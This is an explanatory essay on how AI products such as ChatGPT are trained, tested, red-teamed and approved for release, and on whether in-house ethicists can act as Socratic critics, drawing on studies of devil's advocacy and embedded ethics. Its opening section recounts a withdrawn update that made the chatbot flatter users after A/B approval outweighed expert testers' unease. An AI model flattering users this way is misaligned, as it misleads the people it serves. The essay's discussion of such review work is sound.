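# Ethicists as Critics Inside AI Product Development, and Testing Products for Success as Well as Failure

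## How AI products are built and who reviews them before release

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) employ philosophers or other ethicists to work on their products, and some ask outside advisers to examine a product before release. They may object to a single feature, to how the company plans to sell the product, or to the whole project. An objection's influence depends on when they raise it and on who has the power to change the product or hold it back. Different people have that power at different stages of development.

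ChatGPT is a convenient example because its developer, OpenAI, has publicly described how an update reaches users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process in detail. OpenAI wrote the post in May 2025 after withdrawing an update that had made the chatbot flatter its users. Other large developers follow broadly similar steps, but they use different names for them and have different rules about who decides.

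### Training an update

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. To make an update, OpenAI starts with a base model that can already do this and trains it further. Engineers first train it on examples of ideal answers, some from people and some from existing models. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each reward signal stands in for something the company wants, such as answers that are correct, safe or popular with users, or that follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave.

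The product team, meaning the engineers, designers and managers who build the product and are responsible for its launch, chooses these signals and decides how much weight each one gets. Those choices shape much of the chatbot's character, so the team probably has more influence over how it treats users than anyone who examines the finished model. An ethicist outside the team can advise at this point if asked. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI mentioned no review at this stage that could stop the work. The team tries out many small adjustments separately, merges them into one candidate model, and sends it on for testing.

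### Testing the candidate

An evaluation is a single test or measurement of a model. In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI reserves the word "assessment" for a broader judgement about whether all the evidence, including test scores, documents and interviews, supports a claim about a model.

In an offline evaluation, staff give the candidate model a prepared set of questions, without live users, and score its answers, often using software. The questions cover mathematics, programming, general conversation and personality. For an update of GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI had language models grade the answers, mainly on whether they broke company policy, such as the one on unhealthy emotional dependence. If the scores are disappointing, the product team can send the candidate back for more training. In May 2025, good scores counted as rough evidence that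 users would find the model useful.

Automatic tests miss things, so OpenAI also has its own experienced model designers, who know the Model Spec well, talk with each candidate model. In these sessions, which staff call "vibe checks", the testers judge whether the model comes across as helpful and respectful. That spring, the testers could only advise, and no rule required managers to act on their unease.

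OpenAI treated findings from its safety evaluations as launch-blocking, meaning that under the company's own rules a release could not go ahead until someone had dealt with them. These evaluations mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. The company also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination (fluent but false statements) and deception, but mainly to track progress from one model to the next, and a poor result on either did not directly block a launch.

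The most capable models, called frontier models, go through a further procedure. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff test for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They report the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group, which may ask for deeper tests or an outside opinion and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. A model whose abilities reach the "High" level must have sufficient safeguards before release. The group advises, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The procedure covers only risks that are, among other things, severe and measurable, and whose harm would be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It would ordinarily not cover an update that changes only a chatbot's manner and affects people gradually.

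Red teaming means having people attack or misuse a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. OpenAI uses both staff and outsiders to red-team frontier models and products with risky new features. Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries worked for several months on versions of the model at different stages of training, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Red teamers report the weaknesses they find, and the product team decides how to repair them.

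The last step is an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users of the old one. OpenAI runs the test on a small number of people after the candidate has passed the safety checks. It looks at total thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users don't decide whether the new version launches, but their combined approval can outweigh the unease of expert testers, as it did with the flattering update.

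### Launch and monitoring

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI had announced before May 2025 that the committee could delay a release. In October 2025 the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, got the company to commit to that power before letting it restructure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee also considers harms short of catastrophe. Fortune (2025) gave the example of a chatbot so poorly designed that it damages people's mental health. The committee could therefore act on an ethicist's objection if the objection reached it.

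After launch, staff watch usage and feedback. They can still change the product quickly by rewriting the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) or restoring the previous version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore a previous version in April 2025. Outsiders can now examine the product without the company's permission and complain about it in public, but people are already relying on it by then.

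### What OpenAI has changed since May 2025

In the post describing this process, OpenAI promised to change it. The company would block launches over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, and would hold back a model based on expert judgement even when the A/B test looked good. It also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

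*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in October OpenAI added emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the research behind the change, some by writing ideal answers and some by rating answers from different models. The raters agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which limits how precise a rule for blocking a launch can be when it relies on expert opinion.

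Since 2026 OpenAI has also tested models before release on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how staff take recent chats from users who allow this use, remove identifying details, and have the candidate model replace the old model's answer with its own. They count the undesirable answers to predict how common each fault will be after launch. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might be 15. Some errors were far larger. The method cannot be expected to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. It also covers only one reply at a time, so a harm that develops over months of conversation would be hard to find.

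OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. The framework covers severe harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under it, OpenAI does not release a model if the risk that remains after all safeguards is too high. If OpenAI does release the model, it must record in writing why the risk is acceptable. It may consult outside experts but does not have to.

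Review has also moved earlier in development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers of frontier models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a reinforcement learning run. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra was one of the models it had not released on schedule because they fell short of its standards.

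More findings can stop a release in late 2026 than could in the spring of 2025, but the increase mostly concerns weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. There is less public evidence of change in reviews of how chatbots treat ordinary users. That evidence consists mainly of the promises of May 2025, the mental health tests and the replayed conversations.

### Who may raise ethical objections

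OpenAI named no ethicist in its May 2025 description of its review process. Model designers did the hands-on testing, and safety specialists or users did the other checks. In AI companies generally, people in several roles may raise ethical objections.

An in-house ethicist is a company employee who works on the ethics of its products. The ethicist can see whatever colleagues of the same rank can see. At OpenAI, for example, any employee may ask for a summary of the Preparedness tests and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The ethicist normally needs the company's consent to publish anything about the work.

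Embedded ethics means placing ethicists in a development team from the start of a project. *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (Tigard, 2025) draws on such projects and describes ethicists who work beside developers, often for months, whereas companies more commonly bring them in once the product exists. The company, a university or a research grant may fund the work. Embedded ethicists see design choices while the team is still making them, and their freedom to publish depends on what they agreed with the company at the outset.

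The members of an outside advisory board, such as OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, review a company's products but are not its employees. The company typically appoints them, pays any fee, decides what to show them, and sets terms for what they may disclose.

Red teamers may be employees, contractors or volunteers. Any pay usually comes from the company. They work directly with the model, sometimes in unfinished versions, but seldom see the discussions about its launch. The public tends to learn of their findings through the company's own reports.

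Auditors check a company's claims about its product against evidence. OpenAI, which calls them third-party assessors, sets out its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says it offers all of them payment, which some decline and which never depends on the result. It also says that it gives them early versions of models and, where a test requires it, versions with fewer safeguards, and that they may publish only after it has approved the text in writing. The research organisation METR (2025) reported that one such review of its text did not change its conclusions but led it to remove a reference to a confidential draft.

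OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that staff of METR and three other organisations would work as "embedded assessors". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), they will see some internal models and training processes and speak to some employees, and can publish once the company has redacted confidential material. The assessors examine OpenAI's safety work from outside the product team and do not help to design the chatbot, so this is not embedded ethics, despite the similar name.

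None of these positions comes with the power to change a product or stop its release, so an ethicist or auditor has to persuade someone who has that power. One question is whether ethicists should do this as gadflies, critics who keep asking those in power questions they would rather avoid. The term comes from the Athenian philosopher Socrates, who compared himself to a fly that stings a large and sluggish horse. A second question is how a company could test for success as well as failure, and the answer is far from obvious. With few exceptions, such as the test for emotional reliance, the safety tests look for misuse or malfunction, but a chatbot that works as its makers intended may also change the lives of people who come to depend on it. A third question is how far anyone, whether a critic or the product team, can predict such effects.

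## What a gadfly is and which reviewers are not gadflies

Socrates called himself a gadfly in 399 BC, while defending himself before an Athenian jury against charges of impiety and corrupting the young. His follower Plato later wrote up the speech as *The Apology of Socrates* ("apology" here means "defence"), but nobody knows how closely it follows what Socrates said in court.

In Plato's version (30e to 31c), Athens is "a great and noble steed" whose size makes it sluggish. Socrates is "a sort of gadfly, given to the state by God", and he spends his days settling on one citizen after another to rouse, persuade and reproach them. He says he does this for their good, and he tells the jurors that even his defence is for their sake, because if they kill him they will not easily find a successor.

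According to Plato, Socrates reproached people for their priorities, urging everyone he met, young or old, citizen or foreigner, to care about improving their soul before their body or property. He took no fee for this and neglected his own affairs, and in Plato's *Apology* he offers his poverty as proof. He also tells the jurors, who convicted him and sentenced him to death, that he would refuse to be released on condition that he stop.

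Socrates did not object to support from the city, however. When the court asked him to propose a penalty, he suggested free meals in the public hall where Athens fed its Olympic victors. He was partly provoking the jury, but he evidently thought the city could feed him without changing what he said. His poverty was evidence that he did not need the approval of the people he questioned, and that independence matters more to the definition of a gadfly than the absence of pay.

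### Four conditions

The speech suggests four conditions for being a gadfly at a company. Suppose the company is building a companion chatbot for lonely people.

- The critic questions aims as well as means. Whether the chatbot answers a suicidal user safely is a question about means. Whether the company should want lonely people to spend their evenings with a chatbot is a question about its aim.
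- The critic can raise questions that the company did not choose. Nobody in Athens set Socrates' agenda.
- The critic persists after a refusal. Someone who objects once, hears "no" and drops the matter has given advice. A good answer can end the questioning, but a bare refusal does not.
- The critic does not depend on the company's approval. Few people would die for a question, as Socrates did, but a gadfly must be able to lose the company's goodwill without being frightened into silence.

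A gadfly has to meet all four conditions, but may well be mistaken or tiresome. Persistence and independence are hard to observe until there is a conflict. If managers have accepted every objection a philosopher raised, nobody yet knows what that philosopher would do after a refusal, so a job title seldom shows whether someone is a gadfly.

### Six kinds of reviewer

The table applies the conditions to six people who might criticise the companion chatbot.

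| Reviewer | Questions aims | Chooses the questions | Persists after a refusal | Independent of the company's approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried philosopher | If the job allows it | Partly | Depends on the person | Doubtful |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Only if told to | No | No | No |
| Auditor with a checklist | No | No | On listed items only | Depends on who appoints the auditor |
| Red teamer | No | Partly | Seldom | Seldom |
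| Whistleblower | Sometimes | Yes | Usually | Yes, once the disclosure is made |
| Hostile outside campaigner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the chatbot turns away children and that the company deletes conversations when it says it does. A stubborn auditor can refuse to sign until the company fixes a fault, and may affect the launch more than any gadfly. But the checklist contains only questions that somebody has already agreed to ask, and these are unlikely to include whether to build the chatbot.

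Red teamers have more freedom, since they invent their own attacks, but they still take the product's purpose for granted and look for ways to make it fail. A red teamer who reported that a chatbot caused problems by working exactly as intended would be starting to act as a gadfly.

A devil's advocate argues against a group's preferred option because the group assigned them that role, whatever they privately think. The company picks the position to attack, and the job ends when the meeting does.

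Whistleblowers, insiders who disclose wrongdoing to a regulator or the public, choose which issues to raise and usually no longer rely on the company's goodwill. But many disclosures concern a broken rule or a hidden fact, so an engineer who reveals that the company skipped a safety test may still think the chatbot is a good idea.

The outside campaigner meets all four conditions but is still a difficult case, because a gadfly puts questions to the people in power. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna host Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast that ridicules inflated writing about AI. In one episode, before an audience, they mocked a published interview with Anthropic's philosopher Amanda Askell. Their jokes may change listeners' minds, but Bender and Hanna were talking to the audience, not to Anthropic. A campaigner who goes to the company's annual meeting and demands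 an answer is much closer to Socrates. Socrates also claimed to wish the Athenians well, though he did not convince the jury. A hostile campaigner may not wish the company well, but goodwill is a poor condition because it is so hard to verify.

That leaves the salaried philosopher, who has an obvious reason to want the company's approval. Employees do sometimes disagree with their employers in print. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious* reports that Alexander Lerchner, a senior scientist at Google DeepMind, argued that no computational system will ever become conscious. The article says this appears to conflict with what DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about artificial general intelligence. The conflict is slight, since a machine might do everything a person can do without being conscious. Lerchner's thesis also did not require DeepMind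 to delay or abandon a product, so it shows little about how the company would treat an employee who demanded that.

### Sincere and assigned dissent

A company that finds gadflies unpleasant might appoint a devil's advocate instead, hoping to hear the same objections with less friction. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted this would work and tested it in two experiments. Nemeth describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

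In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight ranges from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw, supposedly from the other three, were pre-programmed. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or made identical arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

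Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in favour of the position they already held, so the exercise seems to have helped them convince themselves that they were right.

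One possible explanation was that participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. In the second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. In every group, an accomplice of the experimenters typed objections from the same script. In one version, the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the accomplice was a devil's advocate whose own opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the script, or known to match it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

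Sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy. The benefit disappeared once the experimenter had asked the accomplice to argue the position, even when everyone knew that the accomplice believed it. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone who is playing a role differently, partly because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

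An in-house ethicist who is paid to raise objections, and who believes them, somewhat resembles the accomplice who was asked to argue a sincere opinion. If colleagues think "she has to say that, it's her job", they may give the objection less thought than if an engineer had raised it unprompted. The analogy is loose, because a company may hire a philosopher for opinions she already holds, and colleagues who work together for years learn what the others believe. The experimenters measured thoughts and proposed solutions, but not whether groups made better decisions, so the results are evidence about how people think when they meet dissent and only indirectly about which products a company would release.

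Later experiments used real disagreement instead of scripts. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes one with 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. The researchers asked each person which option they preferred. They then formed groups of three, some unanimous and some divided, and had some groups use a devil's advocate. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already like. Real disagreement within the group prevented this better than devil's advocacy did.

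*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied escalation, the tendency to put more into a losing choice, in groups of three that made a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. Escalation fell in groups whose members really disagreed and who also assigned one member to play devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role helped an existing disagreement get heard. If so, a company would do better to give the role to someone who already has doubts than to ask a volunteer to argue doubts they don't hold.

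The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a different reason to keep the role. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate* (2019), she recalls persuading a class to ban devil's advocacy by arguing that conversation depends on trust and that nobody should have to take seriously a speaker who does not believe what she is saying. She then admits that she was playing devil's advocate at the time. Her sincere view is that the practice provides "a predictable well of enthusiasm in a given direction". A product team whose members all want to launch may have no sincere dissenter, or none who dares to speak, but an assigned devil's advocate will still argue the other side.

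The Catholic Church has used both appointed critics and gadflies. In 1587 it created the office of devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, and in 1983 it abolished the traditional post. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had publicly called her a fraud, to testify against her. Hitchens had chosen his subject long before the invitation and did not need the Church's approval, so a critic can be invited by an institution and still be a gadfly. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his testimony led officials to examine the evidence more carefully, but offers no proof.

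### A Socratic dialogue at a bank

Some organisations use the Socratic method without employing a gadfly. In *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI*, a paper for a 2025 AI ethics conference, Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe describe a session at a Dutch bank that uses AI to detect fraud and terrorist financing. Seven employees volunteered: four data scientists, two legal specialists and an expert in compliance and ethics. A professional facilitator from outside the bank led the session, which lasted about two and a half hours.

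The group began with the question "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" The word "want" kept the discussion from shifting to law or technical feasibility. Each participant described a related real experience, and they voted to examine one. In the one they chose, a legal specialist had taken a call from a customer whose account the bank had frozen. The customer had an Arabic surname and had given money to an Islamic foundation. Procedure required the specialist to say that the freeze was related to terrorism and to transfer the call. The specialist found the customer's explanation plausible and consulted a manager, who did not change the instruction. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

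The others asked what had happened on the call, then about the employee's doubts and feelings. The facilitator cut off anyone who began to judge or to defend automation. Participants then imagined themselves in the employee's position and said what they would have felt, thought and done. One data scientist would have supported the procedure and would "not feel so bad about it". Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect the customer from it. Finally, the group discussed what should happen in such cases, and the researchers later condensed the minutes into short maxims. Some contradicted each other, for example that empathy is important in judging whether someone is a criminal and that empathy should be kept to a minimum.

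Wilders and colleagues conclude that the session cultivated practical wisdom and the courage to disagree. Their evidence is the conversation itself. They did not compare the participants with other employees, test them before and after, or check later whether they behaved differently. They also don't report any change in the bank's system or its procedure for such calls. They do show that data scientists and lawyers will spend an afternoon questioning a system they helped to build or run, and will disagree about it openly.

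The session met some of the conditions for a gadfly. Participants at least partly questioned an aim, and the bank had not worded the question. But nobody had to persist after a refusal, because nobody asked the bank for anything. The researchers suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions so that junior staff can speak freely. That is sensible for a discussion group, but it also removes the people a gadfly would want to question. One of the maxims was that people feel powerless when others ignore their input from the start.

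### Philosophers at AI companies in 2026

AI companies now employ a number of philosophers. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) names Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic. It also names Iason Gabriel and four others at Google DeepMind, and says there are probably more there. In July it added that Harvey Lederman was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June that the company had "just hired a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026).

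Gabriel, a political philosopher, has been at DeepMind since 2017 and was for a time the only philosopher at a leading AI laboratory. His job was to anticipate the ethical consequences of what his colleagues were building. TNW's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, which summarises a Guardian profile, describes a 2020 paper in which Gabriel argued that it is hard to make a machine follow a set of values and harder to choose the values. He and his team later wrote a 267-page report on AI agents, in which they treat alignment as a relationship between the AI, its user, its developer and society. On that view, an assistant can please its user and still be badly designed, for instance because it flatters.

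Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role* reports that Henry Shevlin joined DeepMind in May 2026 in a new post titled "Philosopher", to work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. His CV also lists a continuing post at the University of Cambridge (Shevlin, 2026). Because he has a second employer, losing DeepMind's approval would not end his career, though this does not guarantee his independence.

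Philosophers at these companies direct many of their questions at the models rather than at executives. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, a summary of an article in The Economist, says that philosophers train models in the Socratic method, which uses feigned ignorance and a sequence of questions to expose contradictions. Experts reportedly find the resulting models less eager to please. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who consults for AI firms, describes something similar in a comment at Daily Nous. He gives a program a moral dilemma, presses on the weak points in its answer and reports to the firm on its reasoning. "My role is solely to evaluate arguments it produces," he writes.

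Others do ask people questions. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher, attended a two-day summit at Anthropic in March 2026, where Christian leaders discussed how its chatbot Claude should respond to users who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves. WNYC's *The philosopher trying to teach ethics to AI developers* says that Sullivan asks questions instead of preaching, to show developers and executives that they have more options than they think. But the discussion, as Michigan Public (2026) describes it, was about how Claude should behave, which leaves open whether grieving people should confide in it at all.

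### Whether the designer of a model's values can be its gadfly

Askell's work raises the problem most sharply, because she helped write the document that sets out Claude's intended character and values. There is a simple argument that she cannot also be its gadfly. A gadfly questions those who have power over a decision. Whoever writes a model's values has some of that power, and so is among the people who have to answer when somebody challenges those values. The writer also works on the assumption that the company will build the model, so a philosopher can do the job superbly without ever asking whether the company should build it.

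One reply is that Socrates claimed to examine himself as well as others, and that philosophers often attack their own earlier arguments. A designer with that habit will probably write better values. But the habit doesn't make the designer a gadfly, because nobody is independent of their own approval, so someone else has to question the document.

The argument does not apply to the company's other decisions. A philosopher who writes a model's values could still press executives about whom they sell it to or how fast they release the next one, and would know more about the model than most outside critics. The practical difficulty is that the philosopher needs engineers and managers to adopt the values, and may hesitate to risk their goodwill by arguing about something else.

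Gabriel comes closer to questioning aims, since he has asked in his published work whom an assistant should serve. TNW reports that Google trains its models not to pretend to be people, partly thanks to him. That influence is valuable, but it doesn't show that he is a gadfly, because an adviser whom managers willingly follow doesn't have to persist after a refusal. Helen King, who sets DeepMind's strategy on responsible AI, compared the work to making a knife, whose maker cannot control how people use it but can cover the blade and warn them. A gadfly would also ask whether to make the knife. None of these accounts describes a philosopher who kept pressing an objection after the company had rejected it. That proves little, since in-house ethicists normally need the company's consent to publish anything about such a dispute.

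## The argument for putting a critic inside the development cycle

A critic on a product team takes colleagues' time and may delay a launch, so a company needs some reason to expect better products in return. The argument for including a critic has four premises.

1. People make morally important choices about a product before its release, and those choices are cheaper to change then than afterwards.
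2. The product team misses or discounts some of them.
3. Someone who has trained in ethics and is free to object will find some of what the team misses.
4. The objection reaches a person who can act on it in time.

If all four premises are true, a company with such a critic gets the chance to correct some choices that it would otherwise have left alone. It gets only the chance, since a manager can hear an objection in time and still reject it, and a correction may not be worth making. The critic also doesn't have to be a gadfly, since a tactful colleague who drops the subject after one refusal could satisfy all four premises. Whether persistence helps a company depends on why its teams neglect problems.

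### Choices made before release

METHAD is an experimental program that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. Two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor developed it, and they searched for facts that the program should take as input, including the patient's likely quality of life after treatment. If they had included only life expectancy, doctors could not have entered anything about quality of life, and the program would have given its advice without it. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) uses the case to explain why ethicists should look for what a design leaves out.

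Reviewers often arrive after developers have made such choices. In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) point out that an ethics committee may first see a medical AI system when it enters a clinical trial, after much of the development is over.

Some decisions about an AI product are much harder to reverse after release than others, even though software is easier to change than a bridge or a drug. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update quickly, and a company can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions in an afternoon. But if a company decides after launch that it chose the wrong reward signals, it has to train the model again. If it decides that it should not sell companionship to lonely people, it has to withdraw a product that customers have paid for and may depend on.

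Hurried repairs also cause new problems. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports that one company introduced a blocklist across all its systems before publicly demonstrating its new products, and that the list broke other systems.

A team knows least about a product's effects when the product is easiest to change, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Premise 1 is therefore most likely to hold for choices that someone can recognize as important early on, such as the product's purpose and the data it learns from.

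### What product teams overlook and what they ignore

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people by video for 30 to 70 minutes each. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice.

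One interviewee, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed, but academics had publicly criticised it several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. This was a tiny sample of personal contacts, but it suggests that a company can employ ethicists without its product managers knowing about them.

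According to This Anthro Life's *Developing Responsible AI with David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus*, which introduces an interview with two researchers on responsible AI, many AI engineers don't consider it their job to make sure their systems are ethical. Newcomers to the profession may be more alert to ethical questions. The future engineers in *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics* (2026) widely expected to face moral questions at work, though they mostly discussed them informally with other students and colleagues.

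Perhaps product teams already see the problems. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed several people who worked on generative AI at different companies. Some said that people inside the company had known before a release about faults that later dominated the news, but nobody had made fixing them a priority. A critic who pointed out such a fault would not have told the team anything new.

Premise 2 still holds, because it covers problems that a team discounts as well as those it misses, but the two kinds of problem require different help. If a team has overlooked a problem, one good question may be enough. If it has noticed the problem and decided that the launch matters more, it needs someone who has authority or who will keep raising it. The case for a gadfly, rather than just an observant colleague, therefore depends mainly on the problems that teams discount.

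Managers can discount harm without having bad intentions. A doctoral student told Ali and colleagues about an internship at a company that made its money by keeping people on its platform. His team looked for evidence that the platform was causing harm outside it. To persuade managers to slow the platform down, the team had to show that carrying on would lose the company more money. He did not think he saw any such evidence while he was there. The company had a precise measure of engagement and only a rough idea of the harm, so managers kept pursuing engagement.

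### Embedded ethics and its trials

McLennan and colleagues proposed a plan for supplying critics in a short 2020 article and worked it out for medical AI in a 2022 paper. Ideally, one or more ethicists would belong to the development team from the first planning meeting until the product is in use. If a project cannot afford that, an ethicist based elsewhere should attend its meetings regularly. A team should not wait until it notices an ethical problem to call in an ethicist, because it may not notice.

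McLennan and colleagues compare the embedded ethicist to a hospital ethics adviser, who helps doctors think through a hard case but usually leaves the decision to them. The ethicist explains which moral theory an analysis relies on and why it suits the project, then offers the developers several defensible options. At the start, the team agrees who makes the final decision and how it will handle disagreements. McLennan and colleagues also say that ethicists should not assume technology is the best answer to a social need, so their proposal allows the ethicist to question a project's aims.

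The idea had a precedent in genomics. The ethicist Jeantine Lunshof spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attended laboratory meetings, helped draft research protocols and co-wrote papers with the scientists. Technology companies now place ethicists in AI teams too, although *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2023) observes that people have seldom called this embedded ethics.

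Willem and colleagues describe seven health projects that have used the approach since 2019. In one, ethicists watched how neuroscientists worked with patients in trials of brain implants. They found gaps in what people understood about the end of a trial, including who would maintain an implant afterwards, and concluded that such trials need exit plans. In another, the team tested models that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. The models performed differently for men and women, especially among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. In a project on care robots, engineers and nurses built a Lego robot together, discussed the values it expressed, and wrote a set of shared commitments for their research.

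The findings about implants and X-rays could affect patients, so they partly support premise 3. But Willem and colleagues were assessing their own work and chose the examples. They did not compare the seven projects with similar ones that had no ethicist. A good statistician might have found the disadvantage to older women without an ethicist's help. The projects were also research consortia, where an ethicist seldom has to ask anyone to postpone a commercial launch.

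Other teams have adopted the approach. *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation* (2026) describes researchers who studied the views of patients and physical therapists while engineers were still developing a wearable sensor for stroke patients. According to *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026), the Center for Neurotechnology kept a dedicated ethics team for ten years. Engineers can evidently work with ethicists for a long time, though that alone doesn't show that the ethicists improve the products.

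Working so closely with developers may also narrow the questions an ethicist asks. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* (2025), which comes from a project with its own embedded ethicists, favours embedding but warns that it can crowd out more fundamental questions, such as those about the growing influence of large technology companies on health care. An ethicist who spends each week on one project's consent forms and data may never ask whether hospitals should depend on those companies at all, which would be a serious failure for a gadfly.

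### Asking questions in laboratories

Erik Fisher, a researcher at Arizona State University, organised a larger set of trials called Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR. The trials placed social scientists and humanities scholars, many of them doctoral students, in laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. There were 30 studies in 13 countries, and each was supposed to last 12 weeks.

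The visitor learned what the scientists did, then regularly asked one of them a set of questions about an upcoming decision: what the scientist needed to consider, what else the scientist could do, and what would probably happen in each case, and to whom. They revisited the answers as new considerations or options occurred to them. The visitor did not recommend anything, and the scientists decided for themselves whether to change their work.

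In his final report to the US National Science Foundation, Fisher said that 93 per cent of the studies found scientists thinking about their work in new ways. Two-thirds recorded a practical change in procedures or in the direction of research. The visitors could choose how far to follow the set questions, which allows a rough comparison:

| Use of the set questions | Number of studies | Studies that recorded a practical change |
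|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | About 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The difference is striking, but the scientists who were questioned were not chosen at random. Those willing to answer questions every week may have been more open to change already. The visitors who asked the questions also judged whether anything had changed.

*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) gives examples from earlier in the programme. Many scientists began by denying that they made decisions. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, at the end of an exercise, a scientist in the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" If skilled researchers can fail to notice that they are making a choice, they can certainly fail to notice its moral side, so the episode also supports premise 2.

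Some of the practical changes were small. After one visitor, Daan Schuurbiers, asked critical questions about safety during a presentation, several people started wearing their lab coats again. A more important change took place in an environmental engineering laboratory, where a researcher dismissed a conversation about the disposal of nanomaterials as "a waste of time". Soon afterwards he stopped throwing them away with the city's ordinary rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not settle the question, and he came to think that the conversation had exposed a gap in policy. In another group, a philosopher, Federica Lucivero, told the researchers that they were justifying their work with two contradictory visions of the future. The director accepted that there might be a tension and suggested it might be time to reconsider the research agenda.

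A year and a half after Schuurbiers left, the director of the second laboratory he visited said that some of the changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought a change lasted only if it related to what the student already wanted from the research.

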